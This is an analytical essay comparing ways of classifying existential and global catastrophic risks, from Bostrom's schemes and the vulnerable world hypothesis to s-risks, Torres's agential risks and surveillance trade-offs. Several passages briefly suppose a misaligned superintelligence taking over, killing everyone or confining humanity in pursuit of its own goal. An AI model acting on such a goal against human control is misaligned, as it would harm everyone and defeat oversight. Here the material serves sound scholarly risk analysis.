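Superintelligence appears in two classes, bangs and shrieks. In Bostrom's example of a bang, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A shriek would result if a superintelligence took over and built a posthuman world around faulty goals. A shriek could also happen if the machine worked perfectly but a small group chose its goals, because the future might then reflect only that group's peculiar values.

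Machine intelligence could also contribute to a whimper. Software minds could copy and modify themselves quickly, so those that spent no resources on play, art or other "unproductive" activities might crowd out the rest. Bostrom suggests that a friendly superintelligence could prevent this by coordinating everyone, so the same technology could cause an existential catastrophe or stop one.

Other causes also fit several classes. A nuclear war is a bang if it kills everyone and a crunch if the survivors never rebuild. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to stay in power could cause a crunch by stopping progress or a shriek by misdirecting it. Because the scheme classifies outcomes, it does not assign each technology to a single class.

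### What changed in 2013

Bostrom's second set of classes depends on "technological maturity", which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could, for example, settle other star systems and redesign human biology.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Asteroid impact, misuse of advanced biotechnology |
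| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A collapse without recovery, a permanent plateau, repeated collapses |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can put right | Unconscious machines replace people, rival factions can never reunite |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later events ruin them | Attack by hostile aliens |

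Bostrom wanted the new classes to draw attention to the whole range of existential risks, because most discussion had concerned only extinction. The names now describe outcomes, and the extinction class is no longer limited to sudden events. It clearly includes humanity dwindling over 500 years because people had too few children, which would hardly be a "bang".

Using technological maturity as a criterion also makes the first two classes easier to apply. Bostrom admitted in 2002 that nobody could identify a shriek without knowing what was desirable. In the 2013 scheme, we can use facts about survival and technology to decide whether humanity has died out or stagnated. Only flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value.

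Bostrom's later classification has no separate class for whimpers. He moved a wasteful race to colonise space from whimpers to flawed realisation, because humanity would reach maturity without the means to prevent such a race. He classed an alien attack as subsequent ruination. The division seems to depend on what people can influence today. We might leave our descendants better able to cooperate, but Bostrom says we can do nothing now about events after a successful transition to maturity.

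The new classes still overlap. Bostrom explains in a note that repeated collapses would eventually end in extinction without humanity ever reaching technological maturity. That outcome meets his definitions of both permanent stagnation and human extinction.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so that our species could evolve or redesign itself without counting as extinct. But a superintelligence built on Earth would presumably count as humanity too. If it killed every human being and then filled the galaxy with factories, his scheme would class the outcome as a flawed realisation because "humanity" had survived, though most people would call it extinction.

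If we know the class of an outcome, we know what we could lose, but little about how to prevent it. Preventing extinction might take vaccines in one case and a rocket that deflects asteroids in another. Bostrom later classified civilisation's vulnerabilities separately, according to who could cause a disaster and why.

### Does existential risk unify Dvorsky's list?

Sandberg calls permanent tyranny and a hellish world "axiological existential risks", after axiology, the study of value. They are existential risks because of what they would do to the value of the future, even if nobody died. His argument runs roughly as follows:

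1. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential.
2. Extinction does this, but so does a tyranny that nobody can ever change, or a world full of extreme suffering.
3. Pathogens, nanotechnology, killer robots and superintelligence could cause extinction. Mind reading and brain hacking could make a tyranny permanent. Conscious machines, virtual prisons and artificial hells could fill the world with suffering.
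4. Therefore all these technologies could cause an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain could make a regime impossible to overthrow, which supports the idea that mind control could lead to permanent tyranny. His argument also explains why a list of such different harms might have a single subject.

However, the third step describes only the worst use of each technology. Suppose a country puts ten murderers in virtual prisons for 1,000 years each. This might be monstrous, but it wouldn't affect anyone else's future, so on Bostrom's grid it is a crushing harm to a few people. Or suppose one city's police force reads suspects' minds until a court stops it. Thousands of people may have lost their privacy, but humanity has kept its potential, so this is a local harm.

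Sandberg's phrase "bad enough approximations" might cover such cases, but not if it means a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani set the threshold for that at the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, which today is more than 800 million people. Neither the prison nor the police force would cause nearly that many deaths. If we instead counted people who lost their mental privacy, a national police force in India or China could pass the threshold, but a city force still could not.

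The phrase might instead mean the same kind of harm on a smaller scale. The ten prisoners would then qualify, because each has permanently lost the chance of a decent life. But so would the victim of a fatal car crash, which Bostrom puts in the same column as existential risk. Cars, ladders and kitchen knives would all "approximate" an existential catastrophe, so the phrase would no longer distinguish the items on Dvorsky's list.

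*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the related question of how much of humanity's potential a catastrophe must destroy to count as fully existential. Bostrom uses the word "drastic", which sets no exact threshold, so it is even less clear what counts as coming close to it.

A better defence of Sandberg is that he was classifying technologies, while the prison and the police force are particular uses. Once one police force has a working mind reader, others can copy it, and eventually a world government might. The invention could therefore raise existential risk even if its first use was limited. Virtual prisons could spread even faster, because software is easy to copy. If someone made a million copies of each of the ten prisoners, they would serve 10 billion years between them, which is more than the combined years that everyone alive today lives through in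 a year.

This defence saves the claim but makes it much less informative. Dvorsky's technologies may all pose an existential risk, but so do many that he left out. Cameras, databases and ordinary computers, for example, could also help to make a tyranny permanent. In 2002 Bostrom even recommended developing surveillance technology, because it might help governments enforce rules against more dangerous inventions.

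Existential risk explains why a weaponised pathogen is worse than an ordinary bomb, but it is not the main reason for objecting to some technologies, such as one used to create a small artificial hell. Someone who opposes torturing one prisoner for 1,000 years would still oppose it if there were no chance of the practice spreading.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

Some philosophers and researchers treat suffering risks, or "s-risks", as a separate category. Max Daniel begins the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017) with a story about a woman called Greta in solitary confinement, then asks the audience to imagine a huge population of uploaded minds going through the same ordeal. A transcript of the talk, *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, adds the example of something like factory farming across a galaxy.

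An s-risk has to involve more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far, and most uses of Dvorsky's technologies would cause far less. Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have been born. If each had suffered severely for only one year, the total would be ten times the 10 billion years that the copied prisoners would serve, without counting animals. A single artificial hell would be an s-risk only if it could grow enormously.

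Whether s-risks are a subclass of existential risks depends on what "potential" means. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish count them as existential under Bostrom's 2002 definition because they threaten to curtail what intelligent life could achieve. They add that most other existential risks would greatly reduce the number of conscious experiences, whereas s-risks would create terrible ones.

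Daniel also calls s-risks a subclass of existential risk, but he allows for exceptions. If suffering filled a quarter of the universe while everyone in the rest flourished, someone who thinks the good outweighs the bad might say that humanity had achieved its full potential. On that view, there would be an s-risk without an existential risk. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering would call the same future a catastrophe.

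It may be clearer to label suffering separately. A draft table in the revision history of *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* does roughly this with examples of a "misaligned" AI, one whose goals conflict with ours. Such an AI could wipe out humanity, or keep people as "pets" and limit their growth without causing immense suffering. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. An AI that filled the universe with suffering would be both.

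Bostrom's 2013 grid could be extended to make this distinction. He notes that one could add a "hellish" level of severity beyond "crushing", for states worse than death, and a "cosmic" level of scope beyond all human generations, but he does not explore either. His four classes therefore place both a future of moderately disappointing lives and a future of endless torture under flawed realisation.

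Grouping extinction and hellish futures together as existential risks could mislead people who set priorities, because the goal of reducing existential risk doesn't settle what to do when preventing one competes with preventing the other. Preventing extinction leaves open both good and hellish futures. Someone who thinks a good future is likely will consider that a clear gain, while someone who expects mostly suffering may prefer to spend money on making bad futures less likely.

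### Whose idea of potential?

Defining a catastrophe as lost potential requires some idea of what humanity ought to become. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that Bostrom's idea comes from a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. They identify three beliefs behind it:

- transhumanism, which sees value in becoming posthuman;
- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing, so that more happy people make the world better;
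- strong longtermism, which can put effects on the distant future ahead of the needs of people alive today.

Their best example is a society that lives fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. This society meets Bostrom's 2013 definition of permanent stagnation, one of four classes he considers comparably serious. Yet most people would surely prefer it to extinction in a nuclear war.

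The definition also conflicts with Dvorsky's list. Bostrom includes the ability to make conscious, superintelligent artificial minds among those of a mature civilisation, while Dvorsky wants nobody to make either conscious machines or superintelligence. A civilisation that could easily build them but chose not to would still count as mature, because Bostrom requires only the ability. But a ban that permanently stopped people from acquiring that ability could cause an existential catastrophe by his definition.

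Cremer and Kemp argue that scholars who advise governments about everyone's future should not rely on one minority ethical view, especially when they may be mistaken about ethics. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, but they don't claim that an unpopular view must be wrong.

One of Bostrom's replies is that people with very different values have reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, rejects the utilitarian approach and describes humanity's future as a shared project that we owe some loyalty. People may also feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Cremer and Kemp answer that these reasons explain why we should care about extinction but don't show that we should put the distant future first. The reasons also don't obviously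 make a peaceful billion years a catastrophe.

Another reply is Bostrom's argument that if we don't yet know what is most valuable, we should keep our options open and improve our ability to choose well. This is a good reason to avoid extinction and permanent tyranny, which leave nobody able to choose differently. It is a weaker reason to avoid the sustainable society, because its members would have kept their options if they could restart technological research whenever they liked, even if they never did.

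Greaves distinguishes between losing potential and losing expected value. A society that could still develop but almost certainly won't has kept its potential, but the expected value of its future may have fallen, at least for someone who thinks technological development would make life much better. Bostrom's definition of stagnation doesn't capture this distinction, because it depends only on whether humanity ever reaches maturity, not on whether it could have.

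The idea of potential can cover more than human interests. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, did not mean to exclude the value of the environment or other animals. Bostrom suggests that a mature civilisation that failed to help suffering wild animals might count as a flawed realisation. These replies broaden the concept, but applying it still requires choosing values.

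Cremer and Kemp propose studying extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of what would make them bad. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, takes a similar approach. It notes the wider meaning of "existential risk" but uses the term for extinction. Researchers can estimate how many people a virus would kill without agreeing on the value of posthumanity. Separating facts from values is harder for flawed realisation, because calling a future flawed is a value judgement.

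### The ranking of genocide

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, raises a different objection. It criticises Bostrom for ranking genocide below existential risk on the grounds that it destroys one people, not all of humanity. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that even the worst disasters of the past were "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, and in 2013 he printed a graph of world population on which the Holocaust is barely visible. The chapter calls his position callous and notes that the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte describes Indigenous peoples as already living after an apocalypse.

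Bostrom's grid partly answers this criticism. He puts genocide in the same column as existential risk, so he treats the harm to its victims as equally severe. He also says that calling a global risk "endurable" doesn't make it acceptable. But he considers existential risks more serious at any given probability because they affect more people, including those not yet born, so the criticism is right about the ranking.

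The chapter also argues that genocide already meets Bostrom's definition. Those who commit it try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth forever, which permanently limits what humanity can be. Bostrom could reply that the loss must be "drastic" for humanity as a whole. He classes even the destruction of cultural heritage as endurable, though it would affect almost all future generations.

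That reply exposes a weakness in the grid, whose scope axis combines the number of people affected with the number of generations. A genocide can end a people forever, so its effects are both local and permanent, but the label "local" does not show how long they last. The same problem would arise with a permanent tyranny in one country. Using separate axes would describe these harms more accurately, but it would not settle whether a people's permanent destruction matters less than humanity's.

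### The four test technologies among the outcomes

Bostrom discusses engineered viruses and superintelligence directly. The table's entries for the other two technologies are based on his definitions and his remarks about surveillance and mind control.

| Technology | Classes of 2002 | Classes of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponised pathogens | Bang; crunch if the survivors never rebuild | Human extinction or permanent stagnation |
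| Artificial superintelligence | Bang or shriek; it could also contribute to a whimper | Human extinction or flawed realisation |
| Mind-reading devices | Crunch or shriek, if they help make a world tyranny permanent | Permanent stagnation or flawed realisation |
| Conscious machines | Shriek or whimper, if a posthuman world is full of their suffering | Flawed realisation, on the same condition |

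Pathogens can cause existential harm without anyone intending it. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The virus does not infect people, but a similar change might make smallpox deadlier. Bostrom would put an accidental release and a terrorist attack in the same class if both killed everyone, although good laboratory practice would prevent only the first.

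Mind-reading devices rank as more serious under Bostrom's classes than in the 1983 hazard study, but only because they could help a tyranny last. If the tyranny would have lasted without them, they add nothing to the existential risk, even though its citizens lose the privacy of their thoughts as well as their freedom.

Dvorsky fears machines that can suffer, while Bostrom's main example about machine consciousness concerns machines that have no experiences. In this example, the machines have replaced people in a rich and capable future, so there may be nobody left to enjoy the wealth. Making the machines conscious could prevent this catastrophe, or turn it into an s-risk if their experiences were terrible.

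## Bostrom's vulnerable world, sorted by who could cause the disaster and why

A treaty may stop a government that fears retaliation from releasing a plague, but it won't stop someone who wants to die along with everybody else. Bostrom's classification by outcome puts an attack by either one under extinction, so anyone choosing safeguards also needs to know who could cause the disaster and what they would want. In 2019 Bostrom published a second classification based on these two factors. It develops a worry that Bill Joy made famous in 2000, when he was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems.

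### Joy's new class of technologies

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics posed two dangers that nuclear weapons did not. First, they could copy themselves, so one engineered organism or tiny machine could become billions, while a bomb explodes only once. Second, they would require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities, so individuals could use them to kill on a scale that once took a government.

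The claim about copying is true of living things, but it doesn't separate new technologies from old ones. Smallpox copied itself long before genetic engineering, and the Soviet Union prepared it as a weapon. Joy's claims about the other two technologies were predictions. He thought the breakthrough that would make self-copying nanomachines possible was quite likely within 20 years, but it hadn't happened by 2020. He also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that robots able to build evolved copies of themselves would soon follow. Software has come much closer to copying itself than robots have, since people can copy an AI program in minutes but no robot can gather raw materials and build another robot.

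The claim about knowledge has held up best in biology. In 2002 researchers in New York State made infectious poliovirus from a published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA ordered by mail, though they were expert virologists. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway, had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain and made nobody ill. For AI, the claim is only half true. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, but someone who steals the finished model needs far less equipment to run it.

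Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research. He admitted that it would be hard to check whether everyone had, because companies were developing these technologies for ordinary commercial reasons. Inspectors would have to look inside businesses and computer networks, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

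His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

1. Governments can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
2. No institution can reliably make governments cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
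3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes this is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Humanity could recover from such an event, so the threshold is well below existential catastrophe. He chose it because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government, and he thinks people would accept such changes to prevent disasters much less severe than extinction.

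He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Thought experiment | Who acts | Why | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups | Hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity | Surveillance and preventive policing |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful governments | Fear of an enemy, or hope of gain | Global governance |
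| 2b | Worse global warming | Millions of ordinary people and firms | Money and convenience | Global governance, with ordinary regulation |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people who make a mistake | They expect the benefits to exceed the costs | Caution and better risk assessment |

A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the first thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object are enough to make one. He can't keep the secret for long, because he can't persuade other physicists not to publish without telling them why. The government could close every physics department, but the physicists would guess the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later, people would set off bombs in hundreds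 of cities.

The danger depends on how much harm one attack can do, as well as on how easily people can get the technology. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

A Type-2a disaster can happen without anyone having unusual motives. During the Cold War, each side had submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither could safely strike first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever attacked first would then have survived almost unharmed, so each government would have had reason to attack before the other did. Watching citizens more closely would not help, because the danger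 would come from the governments. Preventing the disaster would require an authority that could order them to dismantle the weapons and send inspectors to check that they had.

In the third case, carbon dioxide warms the planet several times as much as it really does, so the temperature rises by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C. No single driver or power station could devastate civilisation, but their combined emissions would. Bostrom suspects that even a small incentive could lead people to cause this kind of disaster. He thinks half the world might do something that saved each person 1% of their income, even if the combined effect was ruinous. Because emissions build up slowly, governments could fine polluters afterwards instead of having to catch every one in advance. But governments would still have to agree on the rules, and some would try to benefit from other countries' efforts without making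 any themselves.

Type-0 covers harm that nobody foresees. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test bomb to explode with the force of 6 megatons of TNT, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere. His purest example is a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Experts consider this practically impossible, but their analysis could also contain an error.

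An accident isn't always Type-0. If the physicists of 1945 had found a 1% risk of igniting the atmosphere, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class a resulting disaster as Type-2a, because its cause would be rivalry, not ignorance. More study would reduce ignorance, but rivals may not wait for the results.

### How a technology changes type

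A technology's type depends on how much it costs, who can get it and how well governments control it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapon kills a million people each time someone uses it, that one person in a million would use it if they could, and that each of them manages to do so once.

| Cost of getting started | Who could afford it | Expected private attacks | Expected deaths from them | Type |
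|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 governments | Practically none | Practically none | 2a, if striking first pays |
| $1 million | 20 million people | 20 | 20 million | Still 2a; too few private attacks for Type-1 |
| $1,000 | 2 billion people | 2,000 | 2 billion | 1 |

The weapon is the same in every row. At the highest price, the danger is that ten governments might use their arsenals on one another, which a treaty among them could prevent. At the lowest price, the expected deaths exceed Bostrom's threshold even if every government keeps the peace, so the treaty would still be useful but not enough.

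Controls can offset a fall in a weapon's price. If the weapon needed a part that only licensed suppliers sold, and those suppliers stopped 99% of attackers, the 2,000 attacks would fall to 20. The death toll would be appalling but below the threshold. The same controls would fail against a disease that killed 1.5 billion people per release, because a single release would exceed the threshold. To keep the chance of any release near 1%, each of the 2,000 attackers could have only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting through. This is why Bostrom insists on policing of "extremely high reliability" for the worst cases.

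Research on separating uranium with lasers raises a similar problem in the real world. Lasers might produce weapons-grade uranium with less energy and in smaller buildings than other methods. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on this, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly compensate for making bombs easier to build.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Human reproductive cloning has stayed rare largely because hardly anyone wants it. American attempts in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption failed because anyone could copy the code. A technology that moves from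 type 2a to type 1 therefore becomes harder to ban as more people become able to misuse it.

Sandberg prefers changing the order in which technologies arrive. If vaccines had existed before long sea voyages, he suggests, Europeans might not have brought such deadly epidemics to the Americas. Researchers could similarly develop defences against a dangerous technology before it becomes cheap. This works only if a defence is possible, and Bostrom doubts that one exists against nuclear explosions.

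### Who would press the button?

Bostrom says little about the people in his apocalyptic residual. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, had already tried to classify them in *Agential Risks* (2016). Torres argues that a dangerous tool does nothing without an agent, meaning anyone or anything that can choose its own actions. A peaceful species might therefore be safe in a world full of doomsday weapons, even though just one could wipe out a violent species.

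Torres imagines that everyone has a button that would end the world and asks who would deliberately press it. To want human extinction, a person must be willing to die and must also want everyone else to die. Most governments and political terrorists want neither, because they hope to rule or change the world afterwards. Some attackers might instead want to end modern civilisation while leaving people alive. Torres finds five classes:

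| Agent | Possible motive | What it might seek |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hostility, or a goal that human beings get in the way of | Its own goal, with extinction as a possible result |
| Individuals or groups with a private grudge | Revenge | Extinction or the end of civilisation |
| Ecoterrorists | Protecting nature from humanity | Extinction or the end of industrial society |
| Religious terrorists | Bringing about a prophecy | The destruction of God's enemies, or perhaps of everyone |
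| Rogue states | Power and territory | A permanent world dictatorship |

Some of these classes rest on very little evidence. Torres knows of cults that wanted to kill outsiders and cults that killed themselves, but of no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members. The biggest class may be people with private grudges, who are also the hardest to find because they need not belong to any movement.

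People don't fit the classes neatly, either. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, drove an armoured bulldozer through his town after a dispute over planning rules, then shot himself. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres 2016) uses him to illustrate the mindset of people with a death wish for humanity. Six months later, Torres's longer article uses him as an example of someone who might destroy civilisation without meaning to kill anyone, because some residents said he had tried not to hurt people. Heemeyer also said God had asked him to do it, so he could count as a religious terrorist too. If one author can interpret a well-documented attack in two ways, police would struggle to classify someone who hadn't yet done anything.

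Torres separates deliberate attacks ("terror") from accidents ("error") and thinks far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would want to. Professionals in regulated laboratories already make mistakes with dangerous germs. If a million hobbyists worked with such germs at home, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting one escape in a year, there would be about 100 escapes a year.

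Those escapes fit awkwardly into Bostrom's types. The closest match is Type-2b, because each hobbyist adds a small risk, much as each polluter adds a small amount of pollution. Type-1 doesn't fit because the hobbyists don't want to destroy anything, and Type-0 doesn't fit because they know that germs can escape, so the risk isn't hidden. Licences and safety training would reduce the risk much more than searching for people with violent motives.

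### Is the urn a fair picture?

Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, thinks the urn makes invention look too random. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* compares Bostrom's pessimism about giving up technologies to a driver's despair that a car has thousands of parts. A mechanic knows roughly how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković thinks researchers could likewise map how technologies depend on one another, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn.

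Bostrom partly anticipates this. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their colours. He also recommends slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research. A map would make that easier, but it might also show attackers where to look. Its makers would then face Szilard's problem of how to warn people about a discovery without spreading it.

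Ćirković also objects that Bostrom treats the size of the apocalyptic residual as fixed. He proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies help create the people who want to destroy the world. If so, a surveillance system that became tyrannical would produce more of the attackers it was meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth.

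A novel can illustrate the idea but can't show how often it happens. Nearly all the lone attackers Torres describes lived in democracies, although Torres chose the cases and dictatorships may hide such attacks. Even if Ćirković is right, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the Type-1 risk by only perhaps 5 or 10%. He reasons that a new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and we have little idea which. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the full number would have reached the threshold and half would not. If one attacker is enough, it makes hardly any difference whether there are 8,000 or 4,000.

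### Paying for safety with autonomy

Bostrom thinks a general defence against Type-1 vulnerabilities would require watching almost everyone. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious, an officer reviews them and may send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

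One problem is that the system would accuse many innocent people. If one person in a million is a potential attacker, there are about 8,200 in the world. Software that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 8.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker. Officers could clear most of them, but only by looking even more closely into their lives. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

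The greater danger is that a government would use the system to stay in power. Bostrom accepts that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He says openly that he hasn't weighed these costs fully, and that his argument gives one reason for surveillance without settling whether it would be good overall. He offers several replies to the objection:

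- Designers could divide control, so that the system worked only if several independent bodies agreed, and could blur whatever an investigation did not need.
- Governments could build the system but leave it mostly switched off until a threat appeared. They could not wait for the threat before building it, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead.
- A careful system built in calm times might prevent a harsher one that frightened governments would build in a crisis.

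The second reply is weaker than it seems, because a system that can be started within hours in an emergency can be started just as quickly after a coup. Splitting control helps only as long as the separate bodies stay independent, and a government that wanted to abuse the system would try to take control of them first.

Even so, Bostrom says that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting" in return for protection against Type-1 threats. Humanity could recover from the devastation he defines, but a permanent world tyranny would, by his own standards, be an existential catastrophe. Suppose surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 2%. The first change is eight times as large as the second, so the trade would be worthwhile only if tyranny was less than eight times as bad as devastation.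 Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept the trade, but someone who gives great weight to future generations, as Bostrom does, probably would not unless the weapons could also cause extinction.

This makes it hard to rank kinds of danger in the abstract. If preventing mass death always came first, we would have to accept total surveillance for even a tiny reduction in the risk of a plague, and if autonomy always came first, we would have to let a billion people die to keep cameras out of one laboratory. Few people would accept either rule, and most would want to know how likely each danger was, how long it would last and how much a policy would change it. We can rank policies if we have estimates of these things, but a fixed order of mass death, disvalue and loss of autonomy would lead to bad choices in some cases.

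Some policies also sacrifice much less privacy than others for the safety they provide. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would reduce the privacy of thousands of people rather than billions. They would not stop an attack that needed only household materials, but nobody has shown that such an attack is possible.

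### Where the four test technologies fall

| Technology | Bostrom's type | Place in Torres's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponised pathogens | 1 if small groups can make them; 2a if governments gain by using them | A tool for any of the five agents |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2a in a race; 0 if cooperating builders make a mistake | An agent in its own right |
| Mind-reading devices | None; they could form part of the remedy for Type-1 | A possible means of finding dangerous people |
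| Conscious machines | None, though their mistreatment could resemble 2b | None, unless they choose to attack |

A warning can change a technology's type, as it did for mirror bacteria. If researchers had made them before anyone noticed the danger, the resulting disaster would have been Type-0. Scientists warned of the risk in 2024, so it is no longer hidden. If a company now made them anyway for fear of losing to a competitor, the disaster would be closer to Type-2a.

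Bostrom and Torres disagree about who acts when a superintelligence causes a disaster. Bostrom thinks it is the developer, who may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless, while Torres thinks it is the machine, once it can make its own decisions. These views suggest different safeguards, because an agreement among developers might slow their race but would not control a machine that already had the wrong goal.

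Mind-reading devices, which Sandberg grouped with the dangers, look more like a safeguard in this scheme. Torres suggests that brain decoders might one day help identify people at risk of violence. A freedom tag can record only what someone does or says, so a government that feared a single attacker would have a strong reason to read thoughts as well. Under Bostrom's measure, the harm from this would probably not count as devastation if nobody died and the economy kept growing.

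The suffering of conscious machines could arise in much the same way as the climate damage in the 2b example. Each owner would save a little money by overworking the machines and would cause only a tiny part of the total suffering. Regulation might help, as it does with pollution. But Bostrom defines devastation by comparison with human deaths and lost output, and the machines' labour might increase output.

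## Classifying how catastrophes unfold instead of what starts them

A country that could produce food without sunlight would be better prepared for both a nuclear war and a huge volcanic eruption. Bostrom's four types of vulnerability don't cover eruptions, because people don't cause them. Some researchers therefore classify catastrophes by how they unfold, and pay less attention to the technology or natural event that starts them.

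Sundaram and Mani describe this as a change in how people study global dangers. The first scientists to warn of them usually began with one event, such as a nuclear war, and followed a single chain of consequences. More recent researchers also ask how connections among parts of society could turn a smaller shock into a disaster.

### What fails, how it spreads and why nobody stops it

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024, reprinted from 2018) describes each catastrophe along three dimensions. It classifies scenarios, so one technology can appear in several places.

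| Dimension | Main groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical systems affected | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological | The carbon cycle, human organs, food supply, health care |
| Mechanisms of global spread | Natural processes on a global scale, networks made by people, replicators | Winds and ocean currents, air travel, viruses and computer worms |
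| Failures of prevention and mitigation | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional | A careless technician, an understaffed laboratory, weak international monitoring |

A critical system is one whose disruption, beyond some limit, could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Some, such as human organs, keep each person alive. Others, such as farming and medicine, keep the population at its present size. If modern farming failed, hunting and gathering could still support some people, but not eight billion.

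A pandemic could begin when a virus escapes from a research laboratory. The virus damages people's organs, and if enough nurses and doctors fall ill, the health system may fail too. The virus copies itself, and infected passengers carry it around the world by air. The failures of prevention might include a researcher who misjudged the danger, a laboratory with too few staff, and an international body with no power to enforce its rules.

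If the pandemic had instead begun on a farm because a government spent too little on checking livestock for disease, the virus would still damage the same organs and spread by air travel. Only the failures of prevention would differ, so hospitals could prepare for both pandemics in the same way, but better laboratory inspections would prevent only one of them.

Avin and colleagues' table lists the systems each scenario affects and the ways it spreads. They leave out failures of prevention because including them would split every scenario into many smaller ones. This is a serious gap, since people trying to prevent a disaster need that information most.

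### Why so many catastrophes lead to hunger

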